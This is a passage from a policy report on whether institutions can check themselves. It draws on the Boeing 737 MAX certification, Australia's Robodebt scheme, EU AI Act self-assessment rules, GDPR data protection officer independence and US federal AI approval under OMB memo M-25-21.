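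The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and were hardly neutral about Boeing, but they also cited a survey of the FAA's own aircraft certification employees. In that survey, 54% said the agency did not delegate certification work appropriately, and 56% thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

The FAA had already tried functional separation. A settlement with Boeing that took effect in January 2016 resolved 13 enforcement investigations, some of which had found that employees meant to represent the FAA were representing Boeing. Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two people in charge of its certification unit would not advocate for the company. When the FAA approved the MAX 14 months later, it evidently lacked necessary information despite this written promise of independence.

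Congress reformed the system in December 2020 without abolishing it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act gave the FAA a say over who joins a manufacturer's certification unit and assigned FAA advisers to the unit's members. It also banned companies from interfering with members' work and restricted the FAA's delegation of decisions about new safety-critical features. An expert panel set up under the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation against unit members, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. In the incentive model above, this means Boeing still had some control over b, the assessor's gain from approving a system that ought to fail.

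Boeing's current role in certification depends on whether the approval is a type certificate, which covers a design, or an airworthiness certificate, which covers one finished aircraft. After the crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing these certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced that both had found comparable production quality, and from July 20, 2026, it let Boeing issue all of them again. In May 2025, it had renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years.

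Alternating weeks was a sensible trial, but it was weaker than the back-checks in Gujarat because the FAA was comparing different aircraft, not inspecting the same one twice. Boeing's staff also knew that their results would decide whether the company regained its powers, and they may be less careful now that it has them.

The FAA's own inspection isn't a guarantee either. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Boeing's workers had left out the bolts that should have held it. The aircraft was only a few months old, so it was certified while the FAA was issuing every MAX certificate itself. An inspector at the end of the production line can't see behind a panel that workers have already closed. The FAA now says that giving the final check back to Boeing will free FAA inspectors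 to look for defects earlier in production.

The MAX crashes came from a flawed design, so restoring Boeing's power to approve finished aircraft doesn't bring back the arrangement that failed. The FAA has kept more of the work of approving designs. When it approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas. The review took almost a decade, though part of that time was spent redesigning the engine's anti-ice system.

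### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the closest of these cases to AI, although its central calculation was simple arithmetic. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, used the scheme from 2015 to look for people who had been overpaid. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the underlying policy and law. Both departments belonged to the same ministerial portfolio, and between them they ran the scheme and vouched for its legality.

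The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, but benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the averaging made it look as though she had hidden A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. Unless she could disprove this with old payslips or bank statements, the department would demand money back.

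Lawyers at Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 still indicated that no new legislation was needed. In 2018 Social Services asked an outside law firm, which also concluded that the practice was unlawful. The department left that advice in draft.

After a wave of complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who independently investigates federal agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017. The Ombudsman can compel departments to hand over documents but can only recommend changes. In the report, the Ombudsman criticised the scheme's fairness and its poor communication with the public, but gave no opinion on whether averaging was legal and stated that the debts were accurate on the information the department had at the time. Officials and ministers then quoted the report to defend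 the scheme.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal basis for averaging. It also criticised the office for relying too much on what the departments told it. The office was structurally separate from the departments, with its own head, but for a time its review left the public worse off than no review would have, because an independent report based on the operator's account made that account more credible.

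Another outside check, the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, came closer to working. From 2017 some of its members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department could have challenged those rulings at a higher level, where the decisions would have been public. Instead, it accepted each ruling for that case only and kept using averaging on everyone else.

The scheme began to collapse only when people sued in the Federal Court with the help of legal aid lawyers. In November 2019 the government conceded that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was invalid. The court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people.

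No one afterwards moved the operator and overseer roles into different institutions. The Royal Commission mostly recommended strengthening existing outside oversight. For instance, it proposed a legal duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also wanted tighter rules on leaving legal advice in draft. The government accepted most of the recommendations, at least in principle. These measures address how the checking failed, but they do less for someone who receives a wrong demand in future, because the Ombudsman still can't order a department to stop.

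### Somebody usually knew

The usual argument for letting an institution check itself is that insiders know the most, and in these cases they often did. AEC engineers doubted the emergency cooling rules, MMS had its consultant's report on blowouts, Boeing's certification staff reported problems to their managers, and government lawyers said that averaging was unlawful. At Fukushima, the regulator itself knew about the tsunami risk.

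The knowledge then went to people who had reasons to leave things as they were. Engineers could raise doubts with managers who had schedules to meet, and lawyers could raise them with officials who had promised savings. Few had a safe and obvious way to tell anyone outside the institution. This weakens the argument from expertise, at least for deciding whether a system may be used, because expertise helps only if the expert's bad news reaches someone who is able and willing to act on it.

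The FAA and the Ombudsman, as outsiders, had the opposite problem. They had legal authority they could have used, but they depended on the operator to tell them what there was to worry about. Being separate from the operator did not by itself remove that dependence. The Federal Court did better, partly because the government's lawyers had to defend the legality of averaging against an opponent and could not do so.

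### The cases nobody investigates

All of this evidence comes from disasters and scandals, which is a serious limitation. Governments appoint royal commissions to find out why something failed, so the evidence leaves out cases where a department's computer system worked.

Suppose a country has 100 regulators, and 80 of them also promote or run something. If combining the roles makes no difference and one regulator in 20 has a disaster, five will have disasters on average, four of them combined regulators. An investigator who looks only at the disasters will find combined roles in 80% of them and may conclude that combined roles are dangerous. To see the mistake, the investigator would also have to count the 76 combined regulators that had no disaster.

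Carrigan points out at the start of his dissertation that even if structure contributed to the failures at MMS and NISA, those cases can't establish a general rule. His comparison across agencies partly addresses this problem because it includes agencies that never made the news, and it still finds that combined regulators do somewhat worse. But an agency can score well on its yearly goals while a rare catastrophe becomes more likely.

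A record without major accidents doesn't prove that oversight was good. In 2009, the year before the Deepwater Horizon spill, the US Minerals Management Service had gone 27 years without a spill on that scale. A list of agencies that successfully both promoted and regulated an industry could reasonably have included it.

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, sets interest rates and supervises banks. After the financial crash of 2008, some members of Congress wanted to take supervision away from it. Critics argued that it might use interest rates to protect struggling banks and so hide its own failures as their supervisor. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, replied that close contact with banks gave it information it needed, especially when deciding which banks to lend to in an emergency. Congress let the Federal Reserve keep both jobs, but added a vice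 chairman for supervision and gave consumer protection to a new bureau. Critics could cite Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that hid its debts until it failed in 2008, though the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has no say over interest rates, had not stopped Lehman either.

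## When does European law let an institution certify its own AI?

Governments reorganised their nuclear and drilling regulators only after something had gone badly wrong, but the European Union tried to settle in advance who checks whom in AI. Its 2024 AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems and prescribes how compliance must be confirmed before a system is used. For most of these systems, the provider, or maker, confirms it. In seven of the eight sensitive fields the Act lists, self-certification is the standard procedure, and the provider normally has no other option.

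The high-risk rules do not bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections.

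A provider whose system is on the list can still conclude that it isn't high-risk. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned forms into text.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
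- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusually harsh marks, without replacing the human judgement.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents.

The exemption is never available if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their finances or behaviour.

The provider makes this judgement itself, and nobody has to approve it. The provider must write down its reasoning before it sells or uses the system, enter the system in an EU database, and hand over the reasoning if a national authority asks. It also supplies the main fact behind the judgement, because the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* start from the system's intended purpose "as specified by the provider".

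An authority that suspects a wrong classification can investigate, make the provider comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape them. But the authority must first have a reason for suspicion, and the Omnibus reduced the information that outsiders could use to spot a wrong classification. It deleted a short summary of the provider's grounds and a list of the countries where the system was on sale, both of which the 2024 text would have required in the database entry for an exempt system. A journalist will be able to see that a company claims the "preparatory task" condition, but won't see the company's reasons for claiming it.

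The stated reason was to cut costs and make registration more proportionate. The final version is a compromise, since the Commission had originally proposed dropping registration for these systems altogether. But the provider still has to write the full assessment, so summarizing it would have taken very little extra work. Outsiders could have disputed the summary more easily than any other part of the entry.

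Providers also have little guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2, 2026, but in July the Commission was still consulting on a draft of its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

### Internal control and notified bodies

A provider that accepts that its system is high-risk must put it through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. These requirements include risk management, training data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

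The Act calls self-certification "internal control". *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the procedure in less than a page. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's standards and examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system in use match that documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it in the EU database. The public can read the declaration and usually the instructions for use, but not the test results.

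Under the alternative procedure, in Annex VII, an outside assessor called a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can demand the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it, and carry out periodic audits.

*Article 43* determines which procedure applies:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before use |
|---|---|
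| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied official European standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, if it has not, or if the standards do not exist | A notified body |
| The other seven fields in Annex III | The provider |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires |

The standards in the first two rows are "harmonised standards", which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A system that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The Commission can issue its own "common specifications" instead. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing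 the rest. If the others aren't published in time, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body.

The Omnibus clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. If the law on that product allows self-certification for manufacturers who follow harmonised standards, they can still certify their own products, provided they also follow standards covering the AI requirements. The Omnibus removes machinery from this procedure and instead requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the separate law on machines by August 2028.

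A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. In the seven self-certified fields, the provider therefore decides how much such a system may change before the provider must assess it again.

### Police, migration and asylum

A provider that needs a notified body can normally choose any of them. But for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules for AI already in use, acts as the notified body. The European Data Protection Supervisor fills this role for systems used by the EU's own institutions.

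In these fields the market surveillance authority must be the national data protection authority or a body that meets the same legal conditions for independence. The vendor can't choose a lenient assessor, and the assessor doesn't depend on the vendor for its next contract. In the Gujarat experiment, a package of reforms that included a similar change made pollution auditors far more honest.

The rule has two weaknesses. It applies only when a system goes through the notified-body procedure, so once the missing standards exist, a vendor that follows them can choose to certify police face recognition itself and avoid outside scrutiny. The rule also has the same authority approve a system and later decide whether it breaks the law. If a police face recognition system misidentifies people, the authority may have to admit that it was wrong to approve it.

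Other police AI needs no outside assessor. In Europe, a program that predicts reoffending, as COMPAS does in the United States, would go through internal control unless it relied on profiling alone, in which case the Act would ban it. A police force that developed such a program under its own name would certify it. The program would then appear in a section of the EU database that the public can't see.

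### How independent are the outside assessors?

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI, though they may use such systems where their own operations need them. They also may not sell consultancy that could compromise their judgement. These rules are stricter than those for the accountants whom Moore and colleagues criticised in 2006, who could sell other services to the companies they audited.

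But the provider still chooses the notified body and pays it. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars have criticised the Act for giving assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. The Omnibus changes this for a small group of systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of a very large online platform. If one of these needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf but is still paid directly by the provider.

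The national authorities that enforce the Act have looser rules. Under ai-act-law.eu's text of *Art. 70 AI Act*, they must act "independently, impartially and without bias", but they don't need a separate head or budget, as structural separation would require. The article also lets one authority do several jobs, so the same authority could appoint notified bodies and police the market. Outside policing, migration and justice, a country could presumably give enforcement to part of a ministry that also uses AI.

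### A city ranks benefit applications

Suppose a city gets more applications for housing support than its caseworkers can read in time. It buys a system that scores applicants on how likely they are to qualify, so that caseworkers can start with the strongest cases.

The vendor is the first to judge whether its system is high-risk. Evaluating people's eligibility for public benefits is on the Annex III list, and scoring them on their income and household is profiling, so the system can't be exempted. A system that only flagged applications with missing documents probably could be. A vendor that wanted to avoid the high-risk rules might therefore be tempted to describe its scoring system as a sorting tool.

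If the vendor is honest about this, the vendor goes through internal control. It decides, for example, whether the scores are accurate enough for people with irregular earnings. Then it signs the declaration and registers the system.

The city, as the deployer, must confirm that the system is in the EU database and may not use it if it isn't. As a customer, the city could insist on seeing test results or running a trial, but the Act does not require it to test anything.

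The city must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. *Article 27* requires this of public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. In the assessment, the city describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will supervise the system, and what the city will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

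This makes the city think about its applicants, which the vendor had less reason to do, but the city is still judging its own plan. The Act sets no level of harm at which the city has to give up the purchase. In similar cases the city may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the vendor has made. Since the Omnibus, it may also refer to parts of its data protection impact assessment, a separate exercise under EU privacy law, instead of repeating them. When the assessment is finished, the city publishes a summary in the EU database and sends the results to the market surveillance authority, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply.

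So only the vendor and the city have judged the system before it scores its first applicant. If the city had commissioned the system under its own name, it would have made all of these judgements itself. The definition of "provider" in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, expressly includes a public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name.

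Other people can object later. The city has to tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a woman who is refused support can ask the city to explain the system's part in the decision, and she can complain to the market surveillance authority. She can also appeal where national law allows it. The explanation concerns her own case, so it probably won't reveal that the system consistently ranks people with irregular earnings too low. It might still give her lawyer enough to begin a challenge. In the Robodebt affair, the government began to back down only once it had to defend its method in court.

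The market surveillance authority can see the wider pattern because it can demand the vendor's documentation, and it can order the vendor to fix or withdraw the system. An equality body can also ask for the documentation, although since the Omnibus its right under the Act is to get it through that authority. If the vendor built the system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the vendor while the national authority still supervises the city. The national authority can then ask the AI Office to look into the vendor, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

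For most breaches, a large vendor can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides whether and how much public bodies can be fined, so in some places the city may face little or no fine for a careless assessment.

### Why the legislature chose self-assessment

According to its preamble, the 2024 Act limits outside assessment, at least in the first phase, because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, while the risks in Annex III are of a different kind. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and that internal checks combined with strong enforcement afterwards would be a reasonable solution.

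The choice also follows the tradition of EU product law, which has a common set of eight assessment procedures that divide the checking differently between the manufacturer and outsiders. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the Commission wanted to fit AI into these procedures so that companies wouldn't have to have the same product assessed twice.

Cost was another reason for allowing self-certification, but the Commission's own figures make it a fairly weak one. In 2021 the Commission estimated that verifying compliance might cost a supplier €3,000 to €7,500 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, or about 2% to 4% of the price. The estimate is old and may well be too low, but it would have to be far too low for cost alone to justify skipping outside review of systems used in decisions about people's benefits or jobs.

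The shortage of assessors is a better reason to allow self-certification. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the August 2, 2025 deadline, most member states were behind schedule in naming their AI authorities, which include those that appoint notified bodies. Requiring an outside certificate for every hiring tool in Europe would have created a long queue.

However, the Act treats missing standards inconsistently. A provider of a biometric system must use an outside assessor if there is no agreed standard, presumably because it would otherwise have to decide for itself what counts as good enough. A provider whose system ranks benefit applicants or job candidates has to make the same judgment when there is no standard, yet the Act still lets it certify itself. The tradition of product regulation offers little help here, because the law limits the lead in a toy's paint but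 not how unfairly a ranking may treat people with irregular earnings.

Self-assessment could also prove hard to replace. Article 43 lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven fields, but requires it to consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Of the systems in Annex III, notified bodies currently assess only biometric ones, so they have little reason to hire people who understand benefits or recruitment. Evidence that internal control is failing would have to come mostly from documents that providers do not publish.

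Jacobs and colleagues make a different criticism, about AI in products. Such AI counts as high-risk only if the product already needed a third-party assessment under its own law. Legislators wrote those laws with other hazards in mind, so the classification can miss risks that come from the AI. All four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises private assessors and would become more important if there were more outside assessment. But the gap they describe follows from the text of the Act.

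Other critics think the Act already demands too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, that the Omnibus changes are more cosmetic than real, and that the EU has only gained time.

### When the rules start to apply

The EU has delayed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. The Omnibus attributes the delays to standards and national authorities not being ready on time.

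Systems already on the market get even more time. A provider that sells the first unit of a hiring tool before December 2, 2027 can keep selling the same design without any assessment until it makes a significant change to that design. This rewards companies for launching early and keeping the design largely unchanged.

Systems for public authorities can stay exempt only until August 2, 2030. If the city's vendor launches its ranking system before the rules start, the city could use it for more than two and a half years after they start without either party having to complete the steps described above. Until then, the main legal checks on the system will be ordinary administrative law and EU privacy law, which already requires the city to have a data protection officer.

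## Can a data protection officer hold an employer to privacy law?

In the city that ranks benefit applications, the data protection officer (DPO) is an employee who monitors whether the city obeys privacy law. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a DPO in every EU public authority except the courts, and in companies whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. Its rules are meant to make the DPO independent enough to criticise the employer.

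### Who writes the assessment and who decides

The GDPR puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which in this example is the city. The city must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 35 specifically requires one when an organisation evaluates people systematically by automated means and bases serious decisions on the result, which probably covers ranking applicants for housing support. In the assessment, the city describes the system, explains why it needs the data, assesses the risks to applicants and lists its safeguards.

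During a data protection impact assessment, the city must ask the DPO for advice. The DPO might suspect that the system underrates people with irregular earnings and recommend testing it on last year's applications. The GDPR doesn't require the city to follow this advice, and the DPO has no veto.

Under Article 36, the city must consult the national data protection authority before it starts, but only if the city's own assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards. The authority normally has eight weeks to reply, can add another six, and can forbid the project. If the city concludes that the risk is acceptable because a caseworker will read every application, it doesn't have to send the authority anything. Since consultation would delay the project, a city in a hurry has a reason to reach that conclusion.

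A DPO can take concerns outside the employer, to the supervisory authority. Article 39 of the GDPR makes the DPO the authority's contact point and allows the DPO to consult it on any other matter "where appropriate". Few insiders in the nuclear and Robodebt cases had such a clear route to an outsider. But the GDPR doesn't oblige a DPO to report the employer, and a DPO who does so still has to work there afterwards.

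### Protection from the employer

Under Article 38, the employer must involve the DPO early in every data protection issue and give the DPO enough resources. It must not tell the DPO how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing it. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management, much as an internal auditor reports to the board.

The protection from dismissal covers only dismissals for doing the DPO's job, so an employer that abolishes the post in a reorganisation can say it had other reasons. German law goes further by requiring "just cause" to dismiss any DPO whom the organisation is legally required to have. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) accepted that rule in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (February 2023), but added that national law must not keep in office a DPO who lacks the necessary skills or independence.

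The man in that case, identified as FC in the judgment, had worked for the German company X-FAB since 1993. He chaired its works council, the elected body that represents staff, and from 2015 he was also DPO for X-FAB, its parent and the parent's other German subsidiaries. In December 2017 the companies removed him as DPO at the request of the state data protection officer in Thuringia. FC sued to keep the post, and X-FAB argued that his two roles were incompatible.

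Article 38(6) allows a DPO to have other duties as long as they don't create a conflict of interests. The CJEU held that a DPO may not have any task that involves deciding the purposes and methods of the organisation's data processing, because the DPO has to review those decisions independently. National courts must apply this test case by case, looking at how the organisation works and at its internal rules. The CJEU also stated more broadly that a DPO may not take on duties that could impair their work as DPO, so deciding purposes and methods is the clearest conflict but probably not the only one.

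The case then went back to Germany's Federal Labour Court, which ruled in June 2023 that FC could not hold both posts. A works council decides which staff data to request and how to use them, so its chair, as data protection officer, would be checking decisions he had helped to make. The rule therefore covers more than loyalty to the employer, since a works council chair represents employees.

### What regulators have punished

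Belgium's data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données, had reached a similar view three years earlier. While investigating a telecoms company that had emailed electronic billing invitations to the wrong addresses, it found that the company's DPO was also its director of audit, risk and compliance. The company argued that these three departments only advised the rest of the business. The authority replied in *Décision quant au fond 18/2020 du 28 avril 2020* (2020) that the head of a department decides how that department uses personal data, so the DPO could not independently check any of the three. It also worried about confidentiality for staff, since an internal audit can lead to an employee's dismissal.

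The authority fined the company €50,000 and gave it three months to fix the problem. The decision doesn't name the company, but Cleary Gottlieb's *The Dilemma of the Part-Time DPO* (2020) identifies it as Proximus, Belgium's largest telecoms operator. The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on DPOs. Proximus had a turnover of almost €3.9 billion in 2019, so the maximum was about €78 million.

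The Autorité de protection des données decided partly in the company's favour. Under the company's own chart of responsibilities, colleagues would merely "inform" the DPO of how serious they judged a data leak to be. The authority said that telling a DPO about decisions afterwards would make the role meaningless. But it accepted that in practice the DPO had given an independent analysis before the business side decided. It found this sufficient because a DPO should advise on the final decision without sharing responsibility for it.

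The Berlin fine of 2022 was ten times as large. BlnBDI's *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022), a press release from the city's data protection commissioner, describes an online retailer's DPO who was also managing director of two firms in the same group. Those firms handled customer service and orders for the retailer, so he was supposed to monitor companies that he ran himself. The commissioner issued a warning in 2021, found him still in the post the following year and fined the retailer €525,000. The fine was not yet final when the commissioner announced it. DataGuidance reports that the commissioner imposed €716,575 in fines that year, and this one made up nearly three-quarters of the total.

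In March 2025 Norway's data protection authority fined the telecoms company Telenor 4 million kroner (about €350,000). Pearl Cohen's *Norway's Privacy Regulator Issues Fine for Organizational GDPR Breaches* reports that Telenor had given its DPO no access to senior management for more than a year. MLex's *Telenor faces Norwegian GDPR fine over privacy compliance failures* (2025) adds that Telenor had never assessed whether the DPO was independent, and that it discontinued the DPO arrangement after hearing from the authority. Digital Policy Alert's *Datatilsynet issued ruling in its investigation into Telenor over alleged GDPR violations* reports that the authority ordered Telenor to determine whether the law required it to have a DPO. If a company isn't required to have one, abolishing the post may be the easiest way to comply with the rules on DPOs.

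Other recent fines were smaller. Mondaq's *Conflict of Interest and the Data Protection Officer Under the GDPR* lists a €132,000 fine against Toyota Bank Polska, which had put its DPO under the director of IT security and failed to document its profiling of customers. The Estonian company Asper Biogene paid €85,000 after a breach of sensitive data, but only €5,000 of that was for making a member of its management board the DPO.

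All of these cases concern who the DPO was or whom the DPO could reach, which a regulator can see on an organisation chart. A regulator would find it much harder to see that a company heard a good DPO's objections and launched the system anyway, and doing so is not in itself a breach.

### Common pairings in AI work

It would be very hard to defend a head of AI who is also DPO. A head of AI chooses which systems to build and what data to train them on, and so decides on purposes and methods in the sense of the X-FAB test. The EU regulators' guidelines on DPOs, which the Belgian decision quotes, list the head of IT among the posts likely to conflict with the DPO's role, along with the chief executive and the heads of marketing and human resources.

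A chief information security officer who also serves as DPO is a more arguable case. Both jobs involve protecting data, and a small organisation may have only one person who understands the subject. But security chiefs also buy software that scans employees' messages for leaks, increasingly with AI, and that decision means choosing a purpose and a method. A security officer who picks such tools would probably fail the test, while one who only advises on encryption and passwords might pass. The Polish fine doesn't settle this, because it concerned a DPO who worked under the security director rather than one person who held both posts.

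The Belgian decision clearly suggests that a head of compliance has a conflict of interest when also serving as data protection officer. But its reasoning is very broad, since nearly every head of department decides something about personal data, if only how to keep staff files. The CJEU later insisted on judging case by case, so a compliance chief who writes policies and trains staff might still be able to hold both roles. That is much less likely for one who runs an AI system that screens customers for fraud.

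Whether a DPO can sit on an AI approval board depends on what they do there. Under the guidelines, DPOs should sit on working groups that deal with data processing, so they can clearly attend and advise. Voting is doubtful, because a board that approves a system and sets its conditions is deciding what the organisation will do with people's data. One could fairly argue that a DPO who votes only on legality isn't choosing what the data is used for. But the same DPO must later monitor the system, which could mean criticising a decision they helped make.

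A company that tries to strengthen its data protection officer by adding the power to approve AI systems may break the rule meant to keep the officer independent.

Employers are also giving DPOs new work on AI, ethics and data governance because of the AI Act and other digital laws, according to Global Relay's *Report identifies seven areas of improvement for Data Protection Officers in EU*, which warns that DPOs may face conflicts of interest and overload. Explaining the AI Act to colleagues is close to what a DPO already does. Having the DPO write the city's fundamental rights impact assessment is riskier, because the city would then lose its most independent internal reviewer of the assessment.

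### What DPOs and their employers report

In 2023, 25 European privacy regulators investigated how DPOs work in practice, mostly by questionnaire. EDPB's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), from the board that brings these regulators together, draws on 17,490 replies. Organisations sent 15,108 of them and DPOs only 2,382, and the organisations had reason to flatter themselves. Averages of the national results show a gap between the two groups:

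| Statement | Organisations | DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation always involves the DPO in data protection issues | 28% | 21% |
| The DPO always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
| The organisation follows the DPO's opinions "very well" | 61% | 47% |

Most regulators questioned only one of the two groups, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap. Even the DPOs' answers are fairly favourable. A further 38% rated how well their organisation followed their opinions as "good", and only about 2% chose one of the two worst answers. The EDPB called the results "encouraging" when it announced *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024).

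The answers about conflicting tasks are less encouraging. In the median country, 33% of respondents said that the DPO drafts or carries out impact assessments, although this is the organisation's job under the guidelines. A DPO who does this has to check their own work. About 17% said that the DPO takes part in decisions on data processing, which the CJEU's test forbids, and 14% said that the DPO receives instructions on how to do the job.

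Public bodies seem to give their DPOs less support than private organisations do. Where regulators surveyed only the public sector, an average of 66% of respondents thought the DPO had enough resources, compared with 91% where they surveyed only private organisations. This matters for AI in policing and welfare, where people can't switch to another provider.

Access to top management is also uneven. Most commonly, DPOs reported to top management once or twice a year, and an average of 17% of respondents said the DPO was not expected to report to them at all. If a DPO reports every January and the organisation approves an AI system in March, its leaders may not hear of any objection until the system has been running for most of a year, unless the DPO asks to see them sooner.

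Organisations also often fail to write down why they rejected their DPO's advice. In the median country, only 35% of respondents said they always recorded their reasons. Without a record, a regulator who investigates later may never learn that the DPO objected.

### What the employer still controls

Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, calls the DPO "an instrument of self-monitoring", which is about right. The GDPR gives an organisation someone who knows its systems, must be told about them early and can talk to the regulator. This gives the DPO stronger functional separation than Boeing's certification staff had before the 737 MAX crashes, and if the survey is roughly right, many employers listen to their DPOs.

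But the employer decides how much risk to applicants is acceptable, and usually whether to tell the regulator about the system before launch. The employer also usually sets the DPO's budget, and one regulator in the survey feared that DPOs would soften their criticism to avoid cuts. The GDPR doesn't require the employer to publish the impact assessment, so a rejected applicant may have no way of knowing what the DPO advised.

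The DPO's job is also limited to personal data. A DPO can object if a company trains a chatbot on customers' medical records, but has no special authority to object if the same chatbot explains how to make a poison.

So a DPO can hold an employer to privacy law if the employer will listen, or if the DPO is willing to go to a regulator with the time and will to act. If the city ignores its DPO's warning about people with irregular earnings, the DPO can tell the mayor and then the data protection authority, but can't switch off the ranking system.

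## How do US federal agencies approve the AI they use?

US federal agencies approve their own AI under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. The current rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo better known as M-25-21. The United States has no national data protection authority, so a privacy officer who loses an argument with their agency can't go to one, as a European data protection officer can.

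OMB issued the memo on April 3, 2025, to replace one from the Biden administration. It applies to nearly every executive agency, including independent regulators. It doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and its risk controls don't apply to the intelligence agencies.

### From classification to approval

Suppose an agency that pays benefits wants software to flag claims that may be fraudulent. It must first decide whether this use is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person reviews the output. The memo's minimum safeguards apply only to high-impact uses.

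M-25-21 lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including detecting benefit fraud, matching faces for law enforcement, and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must write down why and notify the agency's Chief AI Officer. The official doesn't need anyone's approval, although the Chief AI Officer can overrule the decision at any time and OMB can ask to see it. The agency must also publish a summary of the decision and the reasons for it, as far as law and government policy allow. The benefits agency might argue, for instance, that its software only puts claims in order for staff to read. Providers in Europe can exempt their own systems on similar grounds.

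If the agency accepts that the use is high-impact, it has to follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the software before launch in a way that reflects real conditions.
- Complete an AI impact assessment before launch.
- Monitor the software in use for errors and harm.
- Train the staff who operate it.
- Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
- Give people a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal.
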